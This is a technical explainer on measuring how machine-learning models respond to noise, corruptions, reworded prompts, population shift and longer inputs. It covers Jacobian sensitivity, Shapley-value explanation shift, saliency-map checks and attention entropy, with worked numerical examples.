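Severity levels were a poor guide to difficulty. Making a picture very dark lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. A person comparing the two pictures would probably expect the opposite. Levels chosen by eye are therefore useful for comparing models on the same corruption, but not for comparing different corruptions.

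Later benchmarks add corruptions that ImageNet-C lacks, and the results vary just as much. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports tests of DeiT-S, a small network, run with a method that reduces the number of image patches it processes. At the highest severity, the network's accuracy was 66.4% on pictures with "brownish" noise and 15.5% on pictures with simulated bit errors.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier experiments in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also cites evidence that training on specific corruptions doesn't carry over to unseen ones, although starting from a network pretrained on a large dataset can help.

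### Small random noise and the Jacobian

For very small noise, a developer can calculate the average sensitivity from the network's derivatives. Let f(x) be the list of outputs for input x. The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives in which J(i, j) is the rate at which output i changes with input value j. Now add a small random number δ(j) to each input value, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance σ². To a first approximation, output i changes by

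Σ J(i, j) · δ(j)

with the sum over all input values j. Squaring this gives terms of the form J(i, j) · J(i, k) · δ(j) · δ(k). The average of δ(j) · δ(k) is σ² if j and k are the same and 0 otherwise, so only the squared terms remain. Adding them up over all outputs gives

E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² · Σ J(i, j)² = σ²‖J‖²

where ‖J‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and its outputs are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The derivatives are 2, 1, 1 and −1, so ‖J‖² = 7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the output by an average squared distance of 0.01 × 7 = 0.07.

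In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the Jacobian norm of thousands of networks and found that those with a smaller norm tended to do better on new images. The Jacobian of an image classifier with 150,000 input values and 1,000 classes contains 150 million derivatives. A developer can estimate its norm without computing them all by multiplying the Jacobian by a few random directions and averaging the squared lengths of the results.

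The approximation fails when the noise is too large for the network to be treated as linear. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) notes that the remaining terms are negligible only for small enough changes. Suppose a classifier has one input x and gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ˣ). At x = 1 this is 99.995%, and the curve is almost flat. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts an average squared change in probability of 0.0000002. The true figure is about 0.14, because the noise pushes x below zero in about 16% of cases and the classifier switches to "not cat". A very confident classifier can therefore seem insensitive by this measure even though ordinary noise often changes its answer.

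Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at edges. The formula is exact within one piece, but it doesn't account for noise that carries the input across an edge. Novak and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which counts the edges an image crosses as it shifts sideways. The formula also assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent. Blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so the cross terms no longer cancel.

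### Showing that sensitivity has increased

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 pictures and the same noisy copies. The noise changes the old version's answer on 40 pictures and the new version's on 70. If 30 pictures are in both groups, the noise changed only the old version's answer on 10 pictures and only the new version's on 40. If the two versions were equally sensitive to noise, those 50 pictures should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

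The two versions also need a common scale. If all the internal features of the new version are twice as large, its Jacobian norm for those features doubles, even if every answer stays the same. Novak and colleagues avoided this by using the derivatives of the probabilities, which predicted how well a network would do on new pictures better than the derivatives of the logits did.

Such a comparison can show whether a change in training worked. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares ordinary models that predict the effects of actions with versions trained with added noise. The versions trained with noise had lower local sensitivity in every task.

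Sensitivity can also change during a single training run. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared its features for clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures. In the first layers, these features became less alike as training continued, especially for severe corruptions. The deeper layers showed no steady trend. When the researchers stopped updating the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%, which suggests that continued training of those layers had made the network less robust.

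A third kind of comparison uses one model and two sets of data. Novak and colleagues measured the sensitivity of a digit classifier along a path through three of its training pictures, with blends of them in between. The network was much less sensitive near the training pictures than elsewhere. If a deployed model is more sensitive to noise this month than last month, the cause may therefore be that the inputs have moved away from its training data, not that the model has changed. Running the old and new versions of the model on both months' inputs would separate the two explanations.

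### Replacing tokens

Text has no exact counterpart to a tiny amount of noise, because a language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between two tokens. Researchers can instead replace tokens one at a time and count how many replacements change the output. The idea comes from the study of functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. The average sensitivity of such a function is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs.

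| Function of three bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 |
| Take the majority | 1.5 |
| Parity (1 if the number of ones is odd) | 3 |

For the majority function, no single flip changes the output for 000 or 111, while two of the three flips change it for each of the other six inputs. The average is 12/8, or 1.5. For parity, every flip changes the output.

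*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) used this measure to compare transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. With random weights, the transformers were much more likely than the LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. For inputs longer than ten bits, the experiment used a sample of bit strings, because the number of possible strings doubles with every bit.

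Average sensitivity doesn't show which tokens matter. A model that always depends on one token can have the same average sensitivity as a model that occasionally depends on many. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) found that average sensitivity could not fully explain the behaviour of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, whose outputs rely on a small subset of their inputs. It proposed noise stability instead, which measures how well a model's outputs agree before and after noise is added to all the inputs at once.

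### Prompt formats and irrelevant sentences

A random replacement often changes a sentence's meaning, so a different answer may be correct. Later tests tried to change a prompt without changing its meaning. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied the format, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between a question and its answer, and found that language models' accuracy could depend heavily on these choices.

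Other researchers altered school arithmetic problems. Shi and colleagues (2023) built the GSM-IC test by adding irrelevant sentences to them. For example, Anna buys four apples and three pears, her brother is 12, and the model must work out how many pieces of fruit she has. A model that answers 19 has wrongly included the brother's age. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in existing problems and, in one part of the test, adding irrelevant statements. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that small changes to a problem can greatly affect how well a model reasons, and notes that the cause is often a shortcut the model has learned.

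### Humanity's First Exam

These tests used models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions, 58% of which include a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change, for example, the names, the order of clauses or the layout. Each model answered every question six times.

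The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions right four times each, 16 answers in total. For a question that the model got right c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions. If a model is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth, the family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, even though 23 of the 24 answers were right.

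The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. Gaps between models were also larger by family score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind by family score.

Two kinds of inconsistency lower the family score. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or it can reliably answer one version of a question correctly and reliably fail another. Averaged over all the models, each kind accounted for about half of the shortfall. But GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly varied between runs. With an accuracy of 97.8%, it would have had a family score of about 70% if its errors had been spread randomly over all its answers. Its actual score was 92.4%, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time.

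A model may fail one variant because that variant is harder, rather than because the model is sensitive to irrelevant details. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. People had checked that the variants used the same logic, but had attempted only the originals under test conditions.

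Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text alone and 64% to 89% on questions with pictures. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A comparison of two models' consistency can therefore depend on their reasoning settings.

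These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People aren't perfectly consistent either; individual raters working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

### Confidence in reworded prompts

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tests ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3. It keeps each question fixed and words the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across these prompts, averaged over all questions. If three prompts for a question produce confidences of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, its score is 0.97.

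Most methods were steady when prompts were reworded, with robustness scores of 0.89 to 0.99 on two sets of questions, one about science and one about less general facts. However, the rewordings were mild, and the score excluded any that changed the answer. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that formatting can affect accuracy.

The methods did much worse when confidence should have changed. Xia and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and measured sensitivity as the average gap in confidence between answers with different meanings, compared with the gap between answers with the same meaning. The scores were only 0.00 to 0.25. At most one of two conflicting answers to a factual question is usually right, so similar confidence in both is of little help in choosing between them.

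One method estimates confidence from the question alone, before the model has written anything, so its estimate can't change with the answer. It scored 1.00 for stability (equal confidence in answers with the same meaning) and 0.00 for sensitivity. In a simulation, a similar estimator that knew only how hard each question was had an expected calibration error of 1 point and an AUROC of 83, neither of which showed that it ignored the answers.

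### When the output should change

A model that ignores its input has no sensitivity to noise. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a flip probability and a Jacobian of zero. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how far a picture's features move when someone edits it, so a network that gives every picture the same features would get a perfect score. When they trained networks to be more robust, they therefore added a second goal of keeping the features useful. Their measure is still useful for ordinary networks, because it predicted quite accurately how much classification would worsen.

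A less extreme version of the problem appears in real models. Saxena and colleagues gave models difficult exam questions with and without the accompanying pictures. The pictures raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7 points, and corrupting them did not lower it on average. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B gained 17 points from the pictures and lost about 2 when they were corrupted. The smaller model looks more robust, but it also gained less from the pictures in the first place. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss from corruption by the gain from seeing the picture.

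Some changes remove or alter information that a model needs. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. A classifier should become uncertain when the object is hidden. Saxena and colleagues found that turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of their 42 graded corruptions at the highest severity. But turning a picture upside down changes the right answer to a question about which of two objects is on top.

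Adding a single word such as "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, and a model that then repeats its earlier answer has made a mistake. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of error in 8% of wrong answers, with models accepting a false premise or solving a well-known puzzle without accounting for a changed detail. A test that scores models only on keeping their answers would count some of these errors as robustness. Researchers can avoid this by including small changes that require a new answer, provided they know what that answer is. They can also reword a question to find out whether it is ambiguous, in which case different answers may all be reasonable.

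## Models moved to new populations: measuring changes in which inputs matter

Noise sensitivity measures how much a model's output changes, but not which inputs the model relies on. This limit can matter when a developer moves a model to a new population. If a developer trains an income model in California and applies it in Puerto Rico, the model stays the same, but different inputs may drive its predictions.

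Salience is how much each part of an input contributes to the output, and researchers estimate it with attribution methods. For data in tables, a popular choice is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

### Shapley values

Let v(T) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set T keep the values of the input in question and the other features take values drawn from the training data. The Shapley value of feature j is

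S(j) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · (v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T))

where the sum runs over every set T that doesn't contain j, |T| is the number of features in T, and p is the total number of features. In words, we reveal the features one at a time, note how much the average prediction changes when we reveal j, and average this change over all possible orders.

Suppose a model predicts a salary of $30,000, plus $10,000 for a degree, $6,000 for a job in a city, and another $8,000 for having both. In the training data, half the people have a degree and half have a city job, independently of each other. For a person with both, the averages are:

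| Features revealed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| Degree | $47,000 |
| City job | $45,000 |
| Both | $54,000 |

Revealing the degree adds $7,000 if it comes first and $9,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, $8,000. The city job adds $5,000 if it comes first and $7,000 if it comes second, so its value is $6,000. The two values sum to $14,000, the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction. Shapley values always add up in this way, a property called efficiency or completeness.

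The interventional version draws the unrevealed features without regard to their relation to the revealed ones, while the observational version preserves that relation. Suppose a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, and the model uses only the centimetres. The interventional version gives the inches no credit, while the observational version gives them half, because either measurement determines the other.

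### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed monitoring a model by comparing its attributions on old and new data. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis, develops the method and tests it further. It has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for familiar examples that the model did not train on.
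2. Compute the attributions for the new data.
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. Measure the detector's AUROC on examples kept out of its training.

The further the AUROC is above 0.5, the larger the shift. The detector works like the domain classifier for hospital data, but takes attributions instead of raw inputs. If the detector is linear, its weights also show which features' attributions have changed most.

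The method is meant to ignore changes that don't affect the model. For a linear model with interventional attributions, the Shapley value of feature j is a(j) · (x(j) − μ(j)), where a(j) is the feature's weight and μ(j) its average in the training data. Suppose the model is 2x₁ + x₂ and the table has a third column, x₃, which the model ignores. If x₃ rises by 1 for everyone, a test on the inputs will raise an alarm, but the attribution of x₃ stays at 0 · (x₃ − μ₃) = 0. Mougan Navarro found the same with a model made of decision trees and 50,000 samples from each distribution. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in the unused feature but no change in the predictions or attributions. (The zero is guaranteed only for interventional values, and the thesis uses observational estimates for trees.)

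In the opposite case, tests on single features miss a change. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Revealing only one feature leaves the average prediction at 0, and revealing both gives x₁x₂, so each feature has a Shapley value of x₁x₂/2. In the new data, each feature keeps the same distribution, but their correlation is 0.2. The average of x₁x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2, so each feature's average Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.1. When Mougan Navarro ran this experiment with trees, tests on the two features detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

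In this example, however, each attribution is half the prediction, so monitoring the predictions would also have detected the change. In another of the thesis's examples, attributions reveal a change that predictions don't. A model predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the average attribution of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1. If the correct answer is still x₁ + x₂, though, the model is as accurate as before, and an alarm would be flagging a harmless change.

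### Synthetic data and US census records

To compare explanation shift with other monitors in a thesis, Mougan Navarro created data in which the correlation between two features increased step by step. The target was the product of these two features plus a third feature. A good monitor's signal should rise with the correlation, so Mougan Navarro scored each monitor by how closely its signal and the correlation were related, on a scale where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

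In a second experiment, Mougan Navarro used US census records to train income models on one ethnic group, then gave them data with a growing share of people from another. The models' inputs did not include ethnicity. One model was a logistic regression and the other used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The detector was a logistic regression throughout.

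| Monitor | Synthetic data | New group, logistic regression | New group, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of important features | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

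Explanation shift did well in every column, but its lead was small. The simplest test on inputs tracked the new group just as well, and the distance between prediction distributions came close in every column without using attributions. The classifier on inputs may also have had an unfair disadvantage on the synthetic data. If it was linear, like the main detector, it could not have detected a change in correlation alone, but a more flexible classifier might have.

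The score in the table is also a poor measure of signal strength, because a monitor's signal can rise in a perfectly straight line and still be too weak to trigger an alarm. When half the new data came from an unfamiliar group, explanation shift had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the model and the detector. Even a perfect detector could have reached only 0.75, because the other half of the data was familiar.

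In a third experiment, Mougan Navarro trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. For income, California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the attributions for place of birth. Puerto Rico also stood out for models that predicted whether people had a job or had recently moved, with citizenship among the main features. But for a model that predicted long commutes, Kansas differed most. The size of the shift therefore depended on the task as well as the place. The method is meant to measure this dependence, although the tasks did not use exactly the same inputs.

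### What an alarm says about accuracy

Explanation shift can't show whether a model has become less accurate, as Mougan Navarro acknowledges. In the example with swapped ranges, the shift is large but the model loses no accuracy. Concept shift can also make a model's answers wrong without changing the attributions.

Companies nevertheless sell attribution monitoring partly as a warning of worse performance. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) note in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that Amazon's and Google's monitoring tools treat changed attributions as a possible sign that a model has got worse. The researchers object that nobody knows when this sign is reliable, and that it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

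Their own method, explanatory performance estimation (XPE), attributes an estimated change in performance to shifts in particular features. It first matches new inputs with old ones by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Each new input then takes the known label of its old partner. For any set K of features, the developer can build a hybrid input that has the new values for the features in K and the partner's values for the rest. The model's loss on this hybrid is

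v(K) = L(f(hybrid), transferred label)

and the Shapley values of v show how much each feature's shift contributed to the loss.

Suppose dirt on a camera lens affects two regions of a picture. The loss is 0.1 when neither region is dirty, 0.1 when only the left one is, 0.7 when only the right one is, and 0.9 when both are. The left region's Shapley value is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1, and the right region's is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. Cleaning the right side of the lens would therefore help more.

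Transferring labels makes sense when the shift is dirt on a camera lens, because the dirt doesn't change what the camera is pointing at. Decker and colleagues prove that if the loss is at most 1 and the shift changes the label probabilities of any input by at most ε, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss. The bound also assumes that the developer knows which old input corresponds to which new one. In practice the developer has to estimate this matching, and a concept shift violates the assumption that label probabilities change little.

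Decker and colleagues tested XPE on four sets of images, including chest X-rays, with eight kinds of damage such as fog and spatter. They undid the damage in some parts of each image and checked whether performance recovered as much as the attributions predicted. For XPE, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. For a baseline that simply compared a new input's ordinary attributions with those of its partner, it was never above 0.32 and usually close to zero. A change in a feature's attribution is therefore a poor guide to whether the shift in that feature did any harm. (The baseline compares matched pairs rather than whole distributions, so this is not a direct test of explanation shift.)

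They also trained a network to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices. As the share of women in the test data rose, XPE assigned a growing share of importance to the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices, while the baselines did not respond. XPE performed much worse on tabular data. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the values in one column with the column's average, the correlation between XPE's attributions and the actual change in loss was 0.12 or less in seven of eight tests.

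### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Mougan Navarro leaves open whether explanation shift would work for images and text. For images, attributions are usually saliency maps, which highlight the most important pixels. Some of these maps hardly depend on the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. It replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should change any map that explains the network's predictions. Maps from plain gradients (the derivatives of a class score with respect to each pixel) and from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge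 detector, which uses no model at all. In a second test, on networks trained on images of digits with randomly shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, a person could still make out a bird in its map, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions had almost no relation to the original. Whether the method seems to pass therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs.

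A monitor built on maps that don't depend on the model's weights would test only the inputs. It could detect that the images had changed, but not whether the change affected the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the results of these tests depend on the data. It uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. On such tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless, though a developer would still need to check it on data like their own. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image network, and the maps changed as they should.

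### Maps that change when the answer doesn't

Attributions can also be too sensitive. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for tiny changes that would alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. One such change moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

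Monitoring doesn't usually involve an attacker, so their results for random noise are more relevant. They randomly raised or lowered the brightness of each pixel by 8 levels, a change that people can hardly see. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, even though the predicted class didn't change. A slightly noisier camera could therefore cause an explanation shift even if every answer remained correct.

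A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and that sensitivity differs between the two pictures, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the maps are wrong. They also found that random noise mainly rearranged small patches of the maps and left their overall shape much the same. Adding up attributions over larger regions before comparing them might therefore give a steadier signal, but would hide small changes.

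### When attributions are no better than guessing

A more basic limit of Shapley values is that they don't show whether a small increase in an input would raise the model's score. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.5, and the average score in the training data is also 0.5. By efficiency, the attribution of income is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But earning slightly more could raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

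Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one feature varies within a limited range around an input. It shows that any rule that answers such a question from the attributions alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the lowest chance of answering "yes" among models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity is the lowest chance of answering "no" among models for which "no" is correct. A coin toss achieves the same. The theorem has four conditions:

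- The attributions are complete, so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on some baseline data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both of these conditions.
- The baseline data include values outside the range in question.
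- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions fail for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

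The alarm in explanation shift is still valid. If the model and the baseline stay fixed, the attributions depend only on the input, so a real difference between two sets of attributions means that the inputs differ. But the theorem undermines a common interpretation of it. In Puerto Rico, a larger attribution for place of birth doesn't establish that changing a person's place of birth would now change the prediction more.

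A developer who wants to know whether a feature affects a model's output can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. With that many runs, the test gives no false alarms and has at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, assuming the model's output can't change faster than its input.

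## Attention heads given longer inputs: measuring attention breadth

Besides computing attributions, a developer can inspect the weights that a transformer's attention heads compute to combine information from different items in the input, such as the words of a sentence. Inputs longer than those in the training data are a form of distribution shift, and they can change how broadly a head spreads its attention.

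### Queries, keys and weights

An attention head starts with a vector for each of n items. Multiplying these vectors by learned matrices gives a key k(i) and a value v(i) for each item, and a query q for the position that the head is updating. The head then computes its output in three steps:

1. It scores each item by the product of query and key, e(i) = q · k(i). These scores are also called logits, though they belong to items and not to classes. (Many models divide them by a constant.)
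2. It turns the logits into weights with the softmax function, a(i) = exp(e(i)/θ) / Σ exp(e(k)/θ), where θ is the temperature.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, y = Σ a(i) · v(i).

The weights add up to 1, so their entropy H measures breadth just as it measures the spread of a classifier's probabilities. With natural logarithms, H is log n if all n items have equal weight.

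### Comparing inputs of different lengths

The highest possible entropy increases with the length of the input. A head that always spreads its weights evenly has an entropy of 2.77 with 16 items and 8.29 with 4,000. Raw entropy can therefore rise just because the input is longer.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. Dividing H by log n gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is an even spread. The effective number of items, exp(H), is the number of equally weighted items that would have the same entropy. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, which is 68% of the maximum and equivalent to 2.6 equally weighted items.

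Neither measure is right for every head, as three simple heads show:

| Equal weights on | H/log n, 16 items | H/log n, 4,000 items | exp(H), 16 items | exp(H), 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4,000 |
| Half of the items | 0.75 | 0.92 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Eight items | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8 | 8 |

A developer has to know what a head is meant to do before calling a change in its breadth a fault. As inputs get longer, H/log n should stay at 1 for a head meant to average all the items, while exp(H) should stay the same for a head meant to pick out a fixed number of them.

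### A head that finds the largest item

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied a task that requires an attention head to pick out one item from a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The model had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It had a single attention head and was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items.

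With 16 items, the head put nearly all its weight on the right one. The weights became more even as the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. Some of this loss may come from the task itself, because the highest priorities are closer together when there are more items. The average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1) for n items, or about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384.

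The researchers also asked Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, for the largest number in a sequence, and measured the entropy of the attention heads in its first block. Entropy rose as the sequences got longer. The entropy was not adjusted for sequence length, so the rise shows that the effective number of items grew, but not that the weights became more even relative to the length. The measurement also covers all the heads in the block, some of which may have nothing to do with finding the largest number.

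### Why the weights have to spread

The spreading follows from the softmax function if the logits stay within fixed limits. Suppose every logit lies between m and M, and call the difference δ. The numerator of a weight is then at most exp(M/θ), and the denominator, which has n terms, is at least n · exp(m/θ). Therefore

a(i) ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ/θ)

for every item. As n grows and δ and θ stay the same, even the largest weight approaches zero.

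Veličković and colleagues prove that the logits do have fixed limits in a broad class of transformers. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The input consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
- The network contains only continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention layers.
- The head can give weight to every item, and not just to a nearby window.
- The temperature is above zero and does not depend on n.

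Because the vocabulary is finite, the numbers in the input vectors are bounded. Continuous layers map bounded sets of vectors to bounded sets, and attention averages vectors, so its output stays within the range of the vectors it combines. The queries and keys, and therefore the logits, stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the input.

How soon the weights spread depends on δ. When the researchers gave Gemma 2B a file of computer code with about 4,000 tokens, the difference between a head's highest and lowest logit averaged 5.69. The best case for such a head is that the right item has the highest logit and all the others have the lowest. At a temperature of 1, the weight of the right item is then

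1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−5.69))

| Items | Weight of the right item | Effective number of items | H/log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 297 | 0.50 | 34 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 2,900 | 0.96 |

In every row, the head gives the right item about 296 times as much weight as any other item, but with 4,000 items the others together outweigh it.

Heads vary widely around this average, however. The highest δ in Gemma 2B was 14.78. In the same best case, a head with that δ would still give the right item 99.8% of the weight among 4,000 items, and the item's share would fall to half only at about 2.6 million items. In the larger Gemma 7B, the highest δ was 32.74, which puts the halfway point above 100 trillion items. The theorem guarantees that the weights of every such head eventually spread, but for some heads this may require inputs far longer than any in use.

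Once an input is long enough, the spreading of attention must cause errors. Veličković and colleagues give the example of one large item among many copies of a smaller one. When the large item's weight is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head's output is the same as if all the items were small. The model must then give the same answer with or without the large item, so it gets one of the two cases wrong.

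### Lowering the temperature

A temperature of zero would give all the weight to the item with the highest logit, however many items there are. But transformers are hard to train at zero temperature, and switching to it after training can reduce accuracy, because on long inputs the right item doesn't always have the highest logit.

Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature only when the weights are widely spread. Their method, adaptive temperature, computes the weights once, measures their entropy and uses it to choose a new temperature:

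θ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

They fitted this formula to examples in which the right item did not have the highest logit, using for each example the temperature that gave the right item the most weight. The formula gives a temperature of 0.79 for an entropy of 1 and 0.48 for an entropy of 2. The method never raises the temperature above 1.

On the task of finding the largest item, it improved accuracy without any retraining, but only slightly:

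| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The same formula did not work well when the researchers added it to an already trained Gemma 2B for thirty algorithmic tasks, such as sorting. Numbers in those tasks often span several tokens, so a head that puts all its weight on one token misses part of the number. When the researchers also used adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all the tasks, though not on heapsort and bubble sort. They call the method ad hoc, and the theorem still applies to it.

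Other researchers have multiplied the logits by log n. If the right item's logit is Δ higher than the others before scaling, its weight becomes 1/(1 + (n − 1) · n^(−Δ)), which approaches 1 as n grows if Δ > 1. The theorem's assumptions no longer hold, because the logits no longer have fixed bounds. But the scaling sharpens every head by the same rule, including those that ought to average.

### Shifts that narrow attention

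The same arithmetic can also narrow attention. If the number of items stays the same but an unfamiliar input increases the gap between the highest logit and the rest, the weights concentrate on fewer items.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, observed this in small transformers they trained to predict a function's value from examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain several points on a straight line and then a new input x, and the model has to predict the line's height at x. During training, the inputs and the functions' coefficients all lay between −1 and 1.

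The researchers then drew the new input from a wider range, −σ to σ, and left the examples unchanged. They measured breadth with 1/Σa(i)², another measure of the effective number of items, which gives large weights more influence than exp(H) does. In the first layer, this number fell to an average of about 1.8 at σ = 9, so the model was combining information from effectively fewer than two items.

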